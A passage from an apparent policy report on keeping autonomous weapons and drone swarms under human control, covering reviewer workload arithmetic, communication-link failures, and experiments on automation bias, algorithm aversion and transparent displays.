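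Swarms also change size during a mission, as drones fail or reinforcements arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour. Accuracy showed no clear pattern when the swarm grew or shrank by two or four drones from one clip to the next, but it dropped when the swarm grew by eight or more. After a small decrease, people tended to report a higher workload than the smaller swarm alone would explain. The task tests only perception, the first part of situational awareness, but the results give a reason not to double an operator's swarm in the middle of an attack. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to set one manageable size for all swarms, because the limit depends on the task, the interface and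 how the swarm behaves.

### Staffing a review desk

Where software finds targets and people review them, the reviewers' workload depends less on the number of machines than on the rate at which proposals arrive. Suppose the software proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper review takes 3 minutes. The reviews then take 180 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep three people busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At 70%, each reviewer works 42 minutes an hour, so every shift needs five reviewers (180 / 42 = 4.3, rounded up).

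Reviewers need the spare time because targets do not arrive at regular intervals. If targets arrive at random and some reviews take far longer than others, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 92 seconds with four reviewers and 21 seconds with five. With three, the queue grows without limit. With one reviewer, an army can keep the workload at 70% only by allowing 42 seconds per target.

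The number of reviewers needed also depends on where the recogniser is used. In the district where one vehicle in fifty was military, it flagged 68 of every 1,000 vehicles, 49 of them civilian. If 1,000 vehicles pass in an hour, reviewing the flags takes five people. The night curfew cut the flags to about 24, which two people could handle. A commander who doesn't know the local traffic can't work out how many reviewers the mission needs.

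### When the link fails

All this assumes that the reviewer's answer reaches the weapon. The Bundestag's researchers single out lost communication links and swarms as special cases for human control. If the link breaks, a weapon that needs a person's approval does not strike, but one that strikes unless a person vetoes the attack goes ahead as if the operator had no objection.

Nayak and colleagues give a system no credit for override if it has no means of aborting, half credit if the abort needs a channel that may be unavailable, and full credit if a designated operator can always abort. Half credit is generous when an enemy can choose when to jam the channel, a familiar danger in Ukraine. Even without jamming, if a link works 95% of the time and the operator needs it once per engagement, the chance that it is down at least once when needed is 14% over three engagements and 40% over ten.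 Jamming raises those chances because it tends to coincide with the attack.

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, reports that DARPA has flown groups of cooperating aircraft under one mission commander, some of them without communications or satellite navigation. The trials indicate that aircraft can continue a mission without a communications link, but they do not settle whether armed aircraft should continue an attack without one.

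*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) asks developers what a disaster-response drone swarm keeps doing when it loses its operator. Developers of armed swarms also need to decide what each drone does when it loses its link to the others. A core concern in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) is how a weapon-carrying drone behaves once it has lost the swarm or its leader. An order to stop might reach the leader but not a drone behind a hill, which could then continue an attack that has been called off. Each drone therefore needs its own rule, for example that its permission to strike lapses unless the operator has renewed it within the last minute.

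*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes a design with some of these features. Fixed safety limits apply to every action, whatever the mission software plans, and a drone that detects something ambiguous delays acting and requests human input. For a weapon, the delay protects people only if the drone keeps holding fire when it receives no answer.

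### What this requires of the weapon and the unit

The arithmetic yields seven conditions for close supervision of a weapon like the munition over the road.

| Condition | How to set it |
|---|---|
| Bounded area and duration | Small enough for the user to foresee what may enter, and for reviewers to examine everything the weapon flags |
| Few engagements | Low enough that a failed link or an overloaded reviewer remains unlikely over the whole mission |
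| Slow enough tempo | The time from alert to point of no return exceeds what operators need in tests, plus waiting |
| Reliable link | Tested under jamming, with any delay subtracted from the time budget |
| Defined behaviour when the link fails | Hold fire by default, separately for each drone |
| Working abort | Effective until a known moment, which operators have practised |
| Enough staff | Nobody busy more than about 70% of the time at the peak rate |

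Boulanin and colleagues had already called for limits on area and time, a way to deactivate the weapon, fail-safes and supervision. The calculations add numbers and indicate which conditions can substitute for others. An army short of reviewers can shrink the area or shorten the mission until its staff can handle the flags. Extra reviewers do not help if the link is dead, and even a perfect link cannot give an operator who has 15 seconds the 25 they need. When the enemy leaves too little time for anyone to react, the only remaining controls are the limits set before activation.

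### Whether human speed defeats the purpose

Armies want autonomy partly for speed, and several of these conditions sacrifice some of that speed. Hepworth and colleagues object that meaningful human control "constrains the operating envelope" because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micro-manage them. But Emily Defina, the ICRC adviser who would limit weapons to human speed if necessary, argues in Grounded Curiosity that armies themselves need human control because people can make sense of unfamiliar situations and changing enemy tactics in ways that machines cannot.

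Her reply doesn't help the ship's crew, who have 23 seconds. The missile would hit if the ship's defences waited for a person to approve each shot. A better defence of her position is that the ship needs less of that kind of control, because its weapon covers a small area for a short time and fires at targets that few civilian objects resemble.

Waiting for a human decision matters much less for the munition over the road, because an 80-second pause for review takes up about 1% of a two-hour patrol. The munition can still fly, search and compare images as fast as its design allows, and only the decision to strike waits for a person. The delay matters more when targets are fleeting. A rocket launcher that fires and drives under cover within two minutes will escape during a three-minute review, and an army that insists on the review has to accept losing such targets.

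If people actually review each proposed attack, faster software alone does not speed up attacks. Suppose an upgrade doubles the proposals reaching the review desk from 60 an hour to 120. Five reviewers who take 3 minutes per proposal and work without a break can clear 100 an hour. After an hour, 20 targets are waiting, and the last of them will wait 12 minutes, by which time a bus may have arrived there. To keep up while spending 70% of their time on reviews, the reviewers would have to cut each review to 1 minute 45 seconds.

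The objection is most serious when it concerns numbers, because autonomy is also meant to let a few people carry out many strikes. At 600 proposals an hour, the desk would need 43 reviewers. An enemy who skips the reviews can strike more often with fewer staff, so an army that accepts Defina's reply gives up a real advantage. It could keep part of that advantage by using the weapons only in places without civilians, or only against targets that nothing civilian resembles, because less would then depend on each review. If it keeps 600 proposals an hour but has only three reviewers, each target gets at most 18 seconds of one person's attention.

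## Experiments on people who supervise or take advice from machines

Extra reviewers and slower weapons give people time to examine a target, but a reviewer can examine a civilian lorry for three minutes and still approve the strike. Psychologists have tested how often people notice a machine's errors. They have mostly studied pilots, drivers and control-room operators, but in the past few years a handful of researchers have tested soldiers and officer cadets.

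### Why people stop checking

Watching for a rare event is hard because most of the time nothing happens. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency, which means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it. An operator supervising a munition over the country road is therefore most at risk when they must also answer a radio and steer a second munition.

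Checking also finds fewer errors as the machine gets better. If a recogniser errs once in 200 proposals and a proper review takes 3 minutes, a reviewer works ten hours for every error found, and most people would start checking less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

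A more accurate machine can therefore improve safety by less than its test results suggest. Suppose one recogniser errs in 10% of cases and alert reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so errors get through in 2% of cases. A second recogniser errs in only 2% of cases, but its reviewers have relaxed and catch only 20% of the errors, so errors get through in 1.6% of cases. The second recogniser makes 80% fewer errors than the first, but the number that get past the reviewers falls by only 20%.

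People who have stopped following a task also lack the awareness of the situation they need to take it over. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, reports that people in automated cars had lower situational awareness than ordinary drivers when they did something else at the wheel. Drivers using cruise control must still watch the road, while those in highly automated cars can look away. Results for partially automated cars, which fall between these two, are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found a harmful level of workload and others found much the same workload as in manual driving.

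People may also defer to a machine partly because they can then share responsibility for a bad outcome with it, which *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes as "moral buffering". An operator who wrongly overrules the software bears that responsibility alone.

### Better on ordinary days, worse when the machine fails

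Engineers grade automation by how far it takes a task, from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. For the munition over the road, these stages would be streaming video, labelling a vehicle as armoured, proposing a strike, and striking.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people and machines together did better on routine work, and people reported a lighter workload. But situational awareness fell, and people coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action.

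That boundary complicates the way armies describe their software. It separates a screen that outlines vehicles from one that ranks them for destruction. A decision-support system can leave every formal decision to a person and still fall on the side where people recover badly from its mistakes.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial systems, doubt that such data can predict performance in real workplaces. They think the behaviour of a complex system emerges from its many parts, and that researchers should observe those workplaces and draw design principles from them. If they are right, the 18 experiments give good reason to test a weapon's controls on its own crew, but would not reliably predict how that crew will perform.

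### Two errors behind one score

People who take advice from a machine can err by following bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Researchers call the second error algorithm aversion. Either error can kill civilians, if the user follows a mistaken recommendation to attack or rejects a correct recommendation not to.

| The machine's advice | If the person follows it | If the person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
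| Strike; the object is a civilian lorry | Civilians die | Civilians live |
| Hold fire; the object is a civilian lorry | Civilians live | Civilians die |
| Strike; the object is an armoured vehicle | The target is destroyed | The target escapes |
| Hold fire; the object is an armoured vehicle | The target escapes | The target is destroyed |

Kahn and colleagues' example of the second row is the American cruiser Vincennes. In their account, its crew rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system in 1988 and shot down an Iranian airliner. They also cite evidence that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, and suggest this is one reason automation bias gets more attention than aversion.

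A single accuracy score doesn't show how often an operator accepts wrong advice or rejects correct advice. Imagine that a machine is right in 90 cases out of 100. An operator who always follows it scores 90% but accepts all ten of its mistakes, including any lorry it misidentifies as a rocket launcher. Another operator who catches eight of the ten mistakes but also overrules eight correct recommendations scores 90% too.

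In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain show this with an experiment on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. They trained 64 engineering undergraduates for about an hour and a half, then gave them a printed grid of missiles and targets and asked them to choose which missile to send to a target that had just appeared. Each student did this once with symbols that ranked three options and once without. Half of the students also received intelligence in their briefing that the computer could not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

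Students decided much faster with the recommendations (partial eta squared = 0.37, a large effect on a scale from 0 to 1). The recommendations made no clear difference to accuracy (p = 0.22, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 22% of the time). But when students had recommendations, they were significantly less accurate if the recommendation was wrong than if it was right (p = 0.024). They took no longer over wrong recommendations than over right ones, so there is no sign that the conflict with the briefing made them stop and think. Cummings and Guerlain left recommendations out of the next prototype.

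Cummings and Guerlain describe a study of icing in which pilots showed the same pattern. Pilots given advice did better than unaided pilots when the advice was accurate and worse when it was wrong.

The overall score in such experiments also depends on how often the researchers make the machine wrong. If *r* is the share of cases in which the advice is right, then

overall accuracy = *r* × accuracy after right advice + (1 − *r*) × accuracy after wrong advice.

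Suppose people score 80% on their own, 95% after right advice and 50% after wrong advice. If half of the advice is wrong, as in the Tomahawk experiment, they score 72.5% overall and seem better off without the machine. They break even when two-thirds of the advice is right. When 95% of it is right, they score about 93%, but they still go wrong in half of the cases where the machine does. An army that recorded only the overall score would not know how its operators handle machine errors.

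### Aircraft spotting in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military theme, which tested about 9,000 adults from the general public in Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, going by the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received a second opinion from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training, but the advice was right about half of the time under either description.

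Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. They combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people switched their answers after an algorithm advised them.

| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
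|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience with AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall fit the prediction, but the right-hand end of the curve is based on few people. The average score on the combined index, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.23, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. The model used for these estimates predicts individual decisions only marginally better than assuming a constant rate would.

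A larger problem is that switching is not always a mistake, since a person who switches after correct advice has used the machine well. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit and no hidden features, participants got an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft right, when guessing would give 2.5. Most of them could hardly do the task, so they had little evidence of their own to set aside. The experiment shows how readily people defer to a machine when they are unsure, but it is weaker evidence of whether a trained observer would give up a correct judgement.

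Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than caused one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Half of the advice was wrong, so switching at random would have given a share of about 50%. Those with more background could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent.

People who did well in practice relied less on the algorithm. Those with five correct answers switched 18% of the time after its advice, compared with more than 25% for those with none. People followed the well-tested human analyst about 24% of the time, regardless of their own practice scores.

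### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To separate the two errors, they looked only at the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

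| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with advice from the algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on its advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on its advice, as a predicted share of rounds in which it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

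The fourth row is the best measure of automation bias here because it covers only rounds in which the machine's advice was wrong. In those rounds, the advice misled cadets less than half as often as it did the public. The margins of error, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, do not overlap.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but accept that their design cannot prove it. Other explanations are possible. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, and although the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public respondents also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI errors a common experience.

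The last row is harder to interpret because its count of rejected advice appears to include rounds in which the cadet's answer already matched the algorithm's. Kahn and colleagues count anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice, so a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as averse. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and advice from the algorithm in four of the nine possible conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with such advice, close to the 516 in the table. In these figures, cadets rejected right advice eleven times as often as they followed wrong advice, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion is much the more common error. The true rate at which cadets turned down a correction must be different, and it cannot be worked out from the published totals.

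The same coding affects the measure of bias, though less visibly. A participant who began with a wrong answer and kept it when the machine agreed would count as having correctly rejected bad advice. In a real targeting cell that would be a serious failure, because the person's and the machine's matching errors would seem to confirm each other.

The researchers' description of the adviser also affected the cadets. They switched 8.5% of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still being tested. For the public the two figures were almost equal. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust, and it is sensible to give more weight to a system that has passed its tests. But both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, so the description did not help the cadets judge the advice. A commander would make a similar mistake by trusting a manufacturer's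 tests that were done on different terrain from where the system will be used.

### Soldiers who distrusted the machine

Two other studies with military participants found little sign that people defer to machines. In the larger one, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

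Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, and criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing. The criticism is fair, but the experiment compares how soldiers respond to officers and to software, without testing whether they respond differently to right and wrong advice. If soldiers approved 90% of strikes proposed by officers and 80% of those proposed by the software, they would show aversion to the software but might still approve most of its mistakes. Their reluctance is also not necessarily an error. A soldier who hesitates over a strike that would kill many civilians may be doing what the rule of proportionality requires, and the mistake might be to hesitate less when an officer proposes it.

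Dobos and colleagues did vary whether the machine was right. In August and September 2024 they showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy twelve video clips each, about 20 seconds long. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues with a remote weapon, and clicked to shoot if an approaching stranger showed hostile intent. The stranger carried a weapon in some clips and only a camera or a phone in others. Labels imitating image-recognition software were correct, incorrect or absent.

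The labels made no statistically significant difference in any of the four analyses. Dobos and colleagues conclude that the trainees relied on their own eyes. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people feel more comfortable with their own senses, even when they accept that a machine is probably accurate.

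What the stranger carried affected trainees' decisions far more than any label did. If the published figures come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that in clear footage trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the object was a camera. In blurred footage, the figure for the camera falls to about 14%. The correct decision with a camera was to hold fire, so on these figures most trainees shot a person who posed no threat. A correct label could have prevented many of these errors, but there is no sign that it did. This is the clearest case in the military experiments of under-reliance that would kill civilians.

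The result still doesn't prove that labels have no effect. The trainees made fewer than 1,000 decisions, divided among four analyses. For correct labels in the clear footage with the rifle or camera, the estimated effect is zero, but the margin of error includes anything from labels cutting the odds of a correct decision by a third to labels raising them by half. In the other set of clips, the trainees were right about 95% of the time in clear footage, which left little room for labels to help.

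### What officers say about trust

Several surveys have measured military personnel's opinions of AI without testing how they use it. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features in descriptions of a system to find which ones change people's answers. According to the Modern War Institute, another of his surveys varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced military technology, including how troops would use it, the intended outcome and the level of oversight.

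*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that service members had doubts about working with such machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight. These are reasonable grounds for trust, and they overlap with what a user needs to know about the machine.

Stated trust is a weak guide to behaviour, though. An officer who says in a survey that every output needs checking may still accept some without checking them. More West Point cadets disagreed than agreed that AI was more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed led by about 27 points. Yet once Kahn and colleagues separated the two groups, people's general attitude to AI did not predict whether they would follow wrong advice. Their AI background did not predict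 it either. That fits poorly with the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found in the larger sample, though a straight-line test could miss a curve.

### From short tests to a crew on duty

Most of the military experiments test advice-taking, which is closer to using a decision-support system than to supervising an autonomous weapon. At West Point, a message invited the cadets to confirm or change their answer whenever they received advice. In the country road example, the operator may get no such message, because the machine has not recognised the bus as a problem. An error of omission is a failure to act when the machine gives no warning, and an error of commission is following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only errors of commission, but errors of omission matter more for weapons that strike unless a person objects.

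The tests were also short. Half of the cadets finished the survey within 12 minutes, and the Australian clips lasted 20 seconds each. Participants had no time to grow bored, so neither experiment can show how people watch after an uneventful hour. The answers also had little consequence. Cadets received 0.1% of the points in a course for completing the survey, however well they did. Fear, fatigue and a superior waiting for an answer could make people rely on the machine more or less.

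The experiments also make machine errors artificially common, which is difficult to avoid because rare errors would yield too little data. The West Point experiment had 2,072 decisions with advice. If the adviser had erred once in 200 times, the cadets would have met only about ten wrong recommendations between them. Participants may learn to expect frequent errors. Since people check a machine less when it is nearly always right, these experiments may understate automation bias and overstate aversion in a crew that has used a reliable system for months.

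The kind of error also affects how easily a person can detect it. A participant in the aircraft test could compare the wings and tail with a printed guide. Kahn and colleagues observe that current AI more often produces plausible falsehoods than obvious failures. If a written summary includes one invented intelligence report among several real ones, the reader has nothing to check it against except the sources.

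Most of these studies tested students and cadets, and almost none tested trained crews. Experience could make crews better at catching errors, because they know their equipment, or worse, because they have seen it work so often. Measuring how often one crew misses errors takes more trials than an army might expect. A crew that catches all 20 errors planted in an exercise could still miss as many as 14% in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it misses fewer than 1%, it would have to catch about 300 in a row.

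## Experiments on displays, explanations and training

An army whose crews approve too many of a machine's errors can change the display, the procedure or the training. Most experiments on these remedies used students, who sent unmanned vehicles on missions or steered ships in simulations. Many of the experiments measured separately how often people accepted correct advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. When the advice is to strike, civilians' safety depends mainly on how often people reject wrong advice.

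Researchers call a display transparent if operators can see, while the machine works, what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Puscas (2022), in the UNIDIR report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes this from explainability, which means reconstructing afterwards how a machine reached its result. Transparency is more useful to operators during an attack, but later explanations can still correct their understanding of the machine before they next use it.

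### Showing the machine's reasons

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft gave 131 students 200 missions each. For each mission, students had 25 seconds to choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send to a search area, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. Rain, traffic and similar factors changed those values along the way. Software recommended one vehicle and was wrong a quarter of the time.

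In half of the missions, the screen showed only how much each consideration counted. In the other half, it also showed bar charts of the software's calculation, with a symbol for each factor it had included. If the software had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing, so an attentive student could find the error.

| | Weights only | Full calculation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
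| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |

Students also reported less workload and more trust when they saw the calculation. But they became better only at accepting right advice. The "accuracy" in the title refers to a measure that combines both rates,

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted),

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The average d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15, almost entirely because of the first term. If a crew reviewed 100 proposed strikes at the same rates, 75 of them correct, the fuller display would lead it to approve about four more of the correct ones. It would approve about seven wrong ones with either display.

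Some of those errors came from the difficulty of the missions rather than from deference. The students chose the wrong vehicle about 17% of the time in practice missions without any advice, and wrong advice raised the figure to about 27%.

Two further experiments and a pooled analysis had similar results. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) combined six experiments that used this task. On average, people who saw more of the software's reasoning accepted correct advice more often and decided faster, but they were no more likely to reject wrong advice and were more inclined to agree with the software overall.

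The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes more encouraging studies, in which more transparency improved both rates. Reliability may explain part of the difference. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people with the fuller display rejected more wrong advice from the less reliable software, but not from the more reliable software. This fits the tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right. It is a problem for weapons because armies will try to field the more reliable kind.

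Showing people more information had a different drawback in an experiment closer to targeting. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) describes a 2014 study by Helldin in which people classified targets with no help, with a proposed classification, or with a proposal and the reasoning behind it. People performed better as they saw more, but they took longer to decide and their workload rose. The third group had far more to read. The bar charts in the Australian experiments may have avoided this drawback because students could take in the symbols at a glance.

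### Several machines on one screen

The Australian students dealt with one mission at a time. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants rated their workload after watching small groups of drones act and give explanations for their actions. Median ratings were 66 and 72.5 in two of the scenarios, and 86 and 84.5 in the two where several events coincided and at least one drone failed to respond correctly. Workload rose with the number of autonomous actions and explanations, although placing each explanation beside the event that prompted the action helped.

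Designers can try to reduce this load by having software suggest what the operator should look at. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) tested such software. Operators followed most of its suggestions and preferred to handle the alerts it suggested over those it omitted. They thought they could manage 7.5 drones with it, compared with 6.8 without it. This is useful if the software ranks the alerts well. In the country road example, however, the danger is a bus that the recogniser has not identified as a bus, and an operator who works through a suggested list may never look at it.

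A screen could instead keep the details hidden until the operator asks for them. Tatasciore and colleagues tried this in 2025 with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. The students opened the fuller display on only 41% of missions, though it took one click and caused no delay. About a fifth never opened it. Overall, the students' decisions were no more accurate with this screen than with either fixed display.

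In the first experiment, the students knew they would lose more of their bonus for a mistake on a "high-risk" mission, but they opened the details roughly as often on low-risk missions. They opened them more often when a mission looked difficult. This is sensible, but it gives little protection against a recogniser that confuses a bus with an armoured carrier, because the image may look clear. The display should therefore show from the start anything that could reveal such an error.

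### Showing how sure the machine is

Boulanin and colleagues suggest that an interface could show the estimated accuracy of its information, perhaps with colours. They credit the idea to a conversation with one expert in June 2019, and later experiments support it only weakly.

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment saw a confidence label beside each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right and "somewhat confident" meant 60%, and the researchers arranged the missions so that both figures were exactly correct. Students rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations labelled "somewhat confident", but only 64% of those labelled "highly confident". They also accepted fewer of the correct recommendations under the weaker label, 87% compared with 91% under the stronger one. The gains and losses cancelled out, and students with labels did no better overall than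 those without.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how many errors people would accept when the machine's stated confidence is wrong. If the software labels 100 recommendations "highly confident" and 90 are right, people who behave like the students would accept 36% of the 10 wrong ones, or about four errors. If the software is then used in a region where only 60 in 100 are right but it still produces the same label, they would accept 36% of 40, or about 14 errors. With the correct label, they would accept about 10. An accurate warning would therefore prevent only about four errors, and people would also reject a few more right recommendations.

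The confidence figures were less informative in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025). Fifty-six students steered a simulated ship past another with the help of software that recommended which way to turn. Half of them also saw the software's confidence as a percentage.

| Difficulty of the situation | Confidence shown | Turn advice that was right | Advice followed, both groups |
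|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| High | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

The percentage shown on screen did not significantly affect how often students followed the advice, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the software. It may have varied too little to make a difference, changing by at most 15 points while the accuracy of the advice ranged from 60% to 100%. Students may also have noticed for themselves which situations were hard.

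Pilots have gained more from such information. In McGuirl and Sarter's study of icing, as summarised by Tatasciore and colleagues, some pilots saw how the system's confidence varied from case to case, while others knew only its overall reliability. The first group was less prone to automation bias, but many of them rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right. Confidence information seems most likely to help when it closely tracks the system's actual errors and the operator has another way to check the advice. A display meant to make people check need not raise their trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) found that operators' trust rose with transparency up to a point, but that adding information about uncertainty did not raise it further.

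Puscas asks whether an "87% probability" that something is a legitimate target is enough to attack, what the other 13% consists of, and whether the operator would decide differently if the screen showed 13% uncertainty instead. The number combines at least two questions: whether the software has identified the object correctly and whether the law permits an attack on it. A recogniser's score can help answer only the first, and even then it can mislead an operator if it doesn't account for the share of local traffic that is military.

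### When explanations persuade

Chan reports a 2009 experiment by Lim, Dey and Avrahami that compared several kinds of explanation of a machine's actions. Explaining why the machine had acted as it did improved people's understanding most, and also increased their trust and their acceptance of its actions. In a separate study of surveillance work, showing the context behind a recommendation improved performance only when the workload was high.

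Accepting more of a machine's advice is an improvement only if the advice is right. Tatasciore and colleagues summarise an experiment involving several unmanned vehicles, in which Bhaskara and colleagues found that people with a more transparent display rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong. The display showed the reasons for the advice, but people apparently did not use them to check it.

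An explanation given in advance can have a similar effect. Ships should generally turn right and pass behind a vessel they might hit. In an earlier experiment, students often refused advice that broke this rule by telling them to turn left. For their first experiment, with 72 students, Pharmer and colleagues built the rule into the software's calculation and told the students so. These students followed 72% of the turn advice, compared with 66% in the earlier experiment, and the increase came from left turns. Across the two experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, however, the ships passed at about the same distance as before. The researchers changed both the software and the instructions, and they compared separate groups of students, so the explanation may not account for all of the increase.

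The explanation removed the students' reason for objecting to a left turn. A crew could react the same way if told that its targeting software "takes nearby civilians into account". An operator who has noticed something odd beside the road might assume the software has already allowed for it, when in fact its sensors have failed to detect the bus.

According to Puscas, explanations can also reinforce a mistaken idea of how the machine works, overwhelm the user with detail, or persuade people who ought to check further. Many of the visual tools that engineers use to inspect machine-learning systems make sense mainly to specialists in the field. For an operator with little time, the explanation may be one more thing to review. Puscas also raises the concern that if a weapon's reasoning were completely open to view, investigators might unfairly put all the blame for an error on the operator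 who failed to spot it.

### Judging before the machine does

Another approach is to have people record their own answer before they see the machine's. If an operator has already written "lorry" and the software then labels the object "rocket launcher", the disagreement is hard to overlook.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested a more drastic version by removing the recommendation altogether. Each of 142 students completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The software picked the right vehicle in 82.5% of cases. Two of the three groups also saw charts of its calculations, which sometimes contained errors, and had to say after each mission whether the charts were accurate.

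| | With recommendation | Without |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct choice of vehicle | 89% | 85% |
| Correct verdict on the charts | 93% | 94% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 16.1 s | 17.4 s |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | 61.5 | 58.5 |

Without a recommendation, students examined the charts slightly better, but they made more wrong choices, took 8% longer and liked the system less. The result depends on how good the advice is, and these recommendations were right more than four times in five. In the district where only 28% of flagged vehicles are military, removing the software's label might have much smaller drawbacks and prevent more errors, though this experiment didn't test advice that was wrong so often.

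Asking for the person's judgement before showing the recommendation might keep the benefits of both. The aircraft-spotting experiments by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin used this order for every participant, so they cannot show how much it contributed to the low rate at which cadets followed wrong advice. Measuring that would require a comparison group that saw the adviser's answer first.

Some desks have enough staff to absorb the extra time. If a first judgement adds 30 seconds to a three-minute review, 60 proposals an hour take 210 minutes of work, which five reviewers can do while staying at the 70% limit. A ship's crew with 23 seconds does not have time for this step. Tired operators may also click any answer to get to the recommendation. A specific question may help, such as asking the operator to mark every person near the vehicle, which at least requires looking for them. British research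 that Boulanin and colleagues cite found people "far more mentally engaged" when they search for a defined object or look for anomalies.

### Training that keeps up with the machine

Almost every participant in these experiments received a warning, but people can't tell from a general warning which recommendation to doubt. In the 2024 experiment, the instructions described the software as "only reasonably reliable", and the students learned after each mission whether it had been right. They still accepted more than a quarter of its wrong recommendations.

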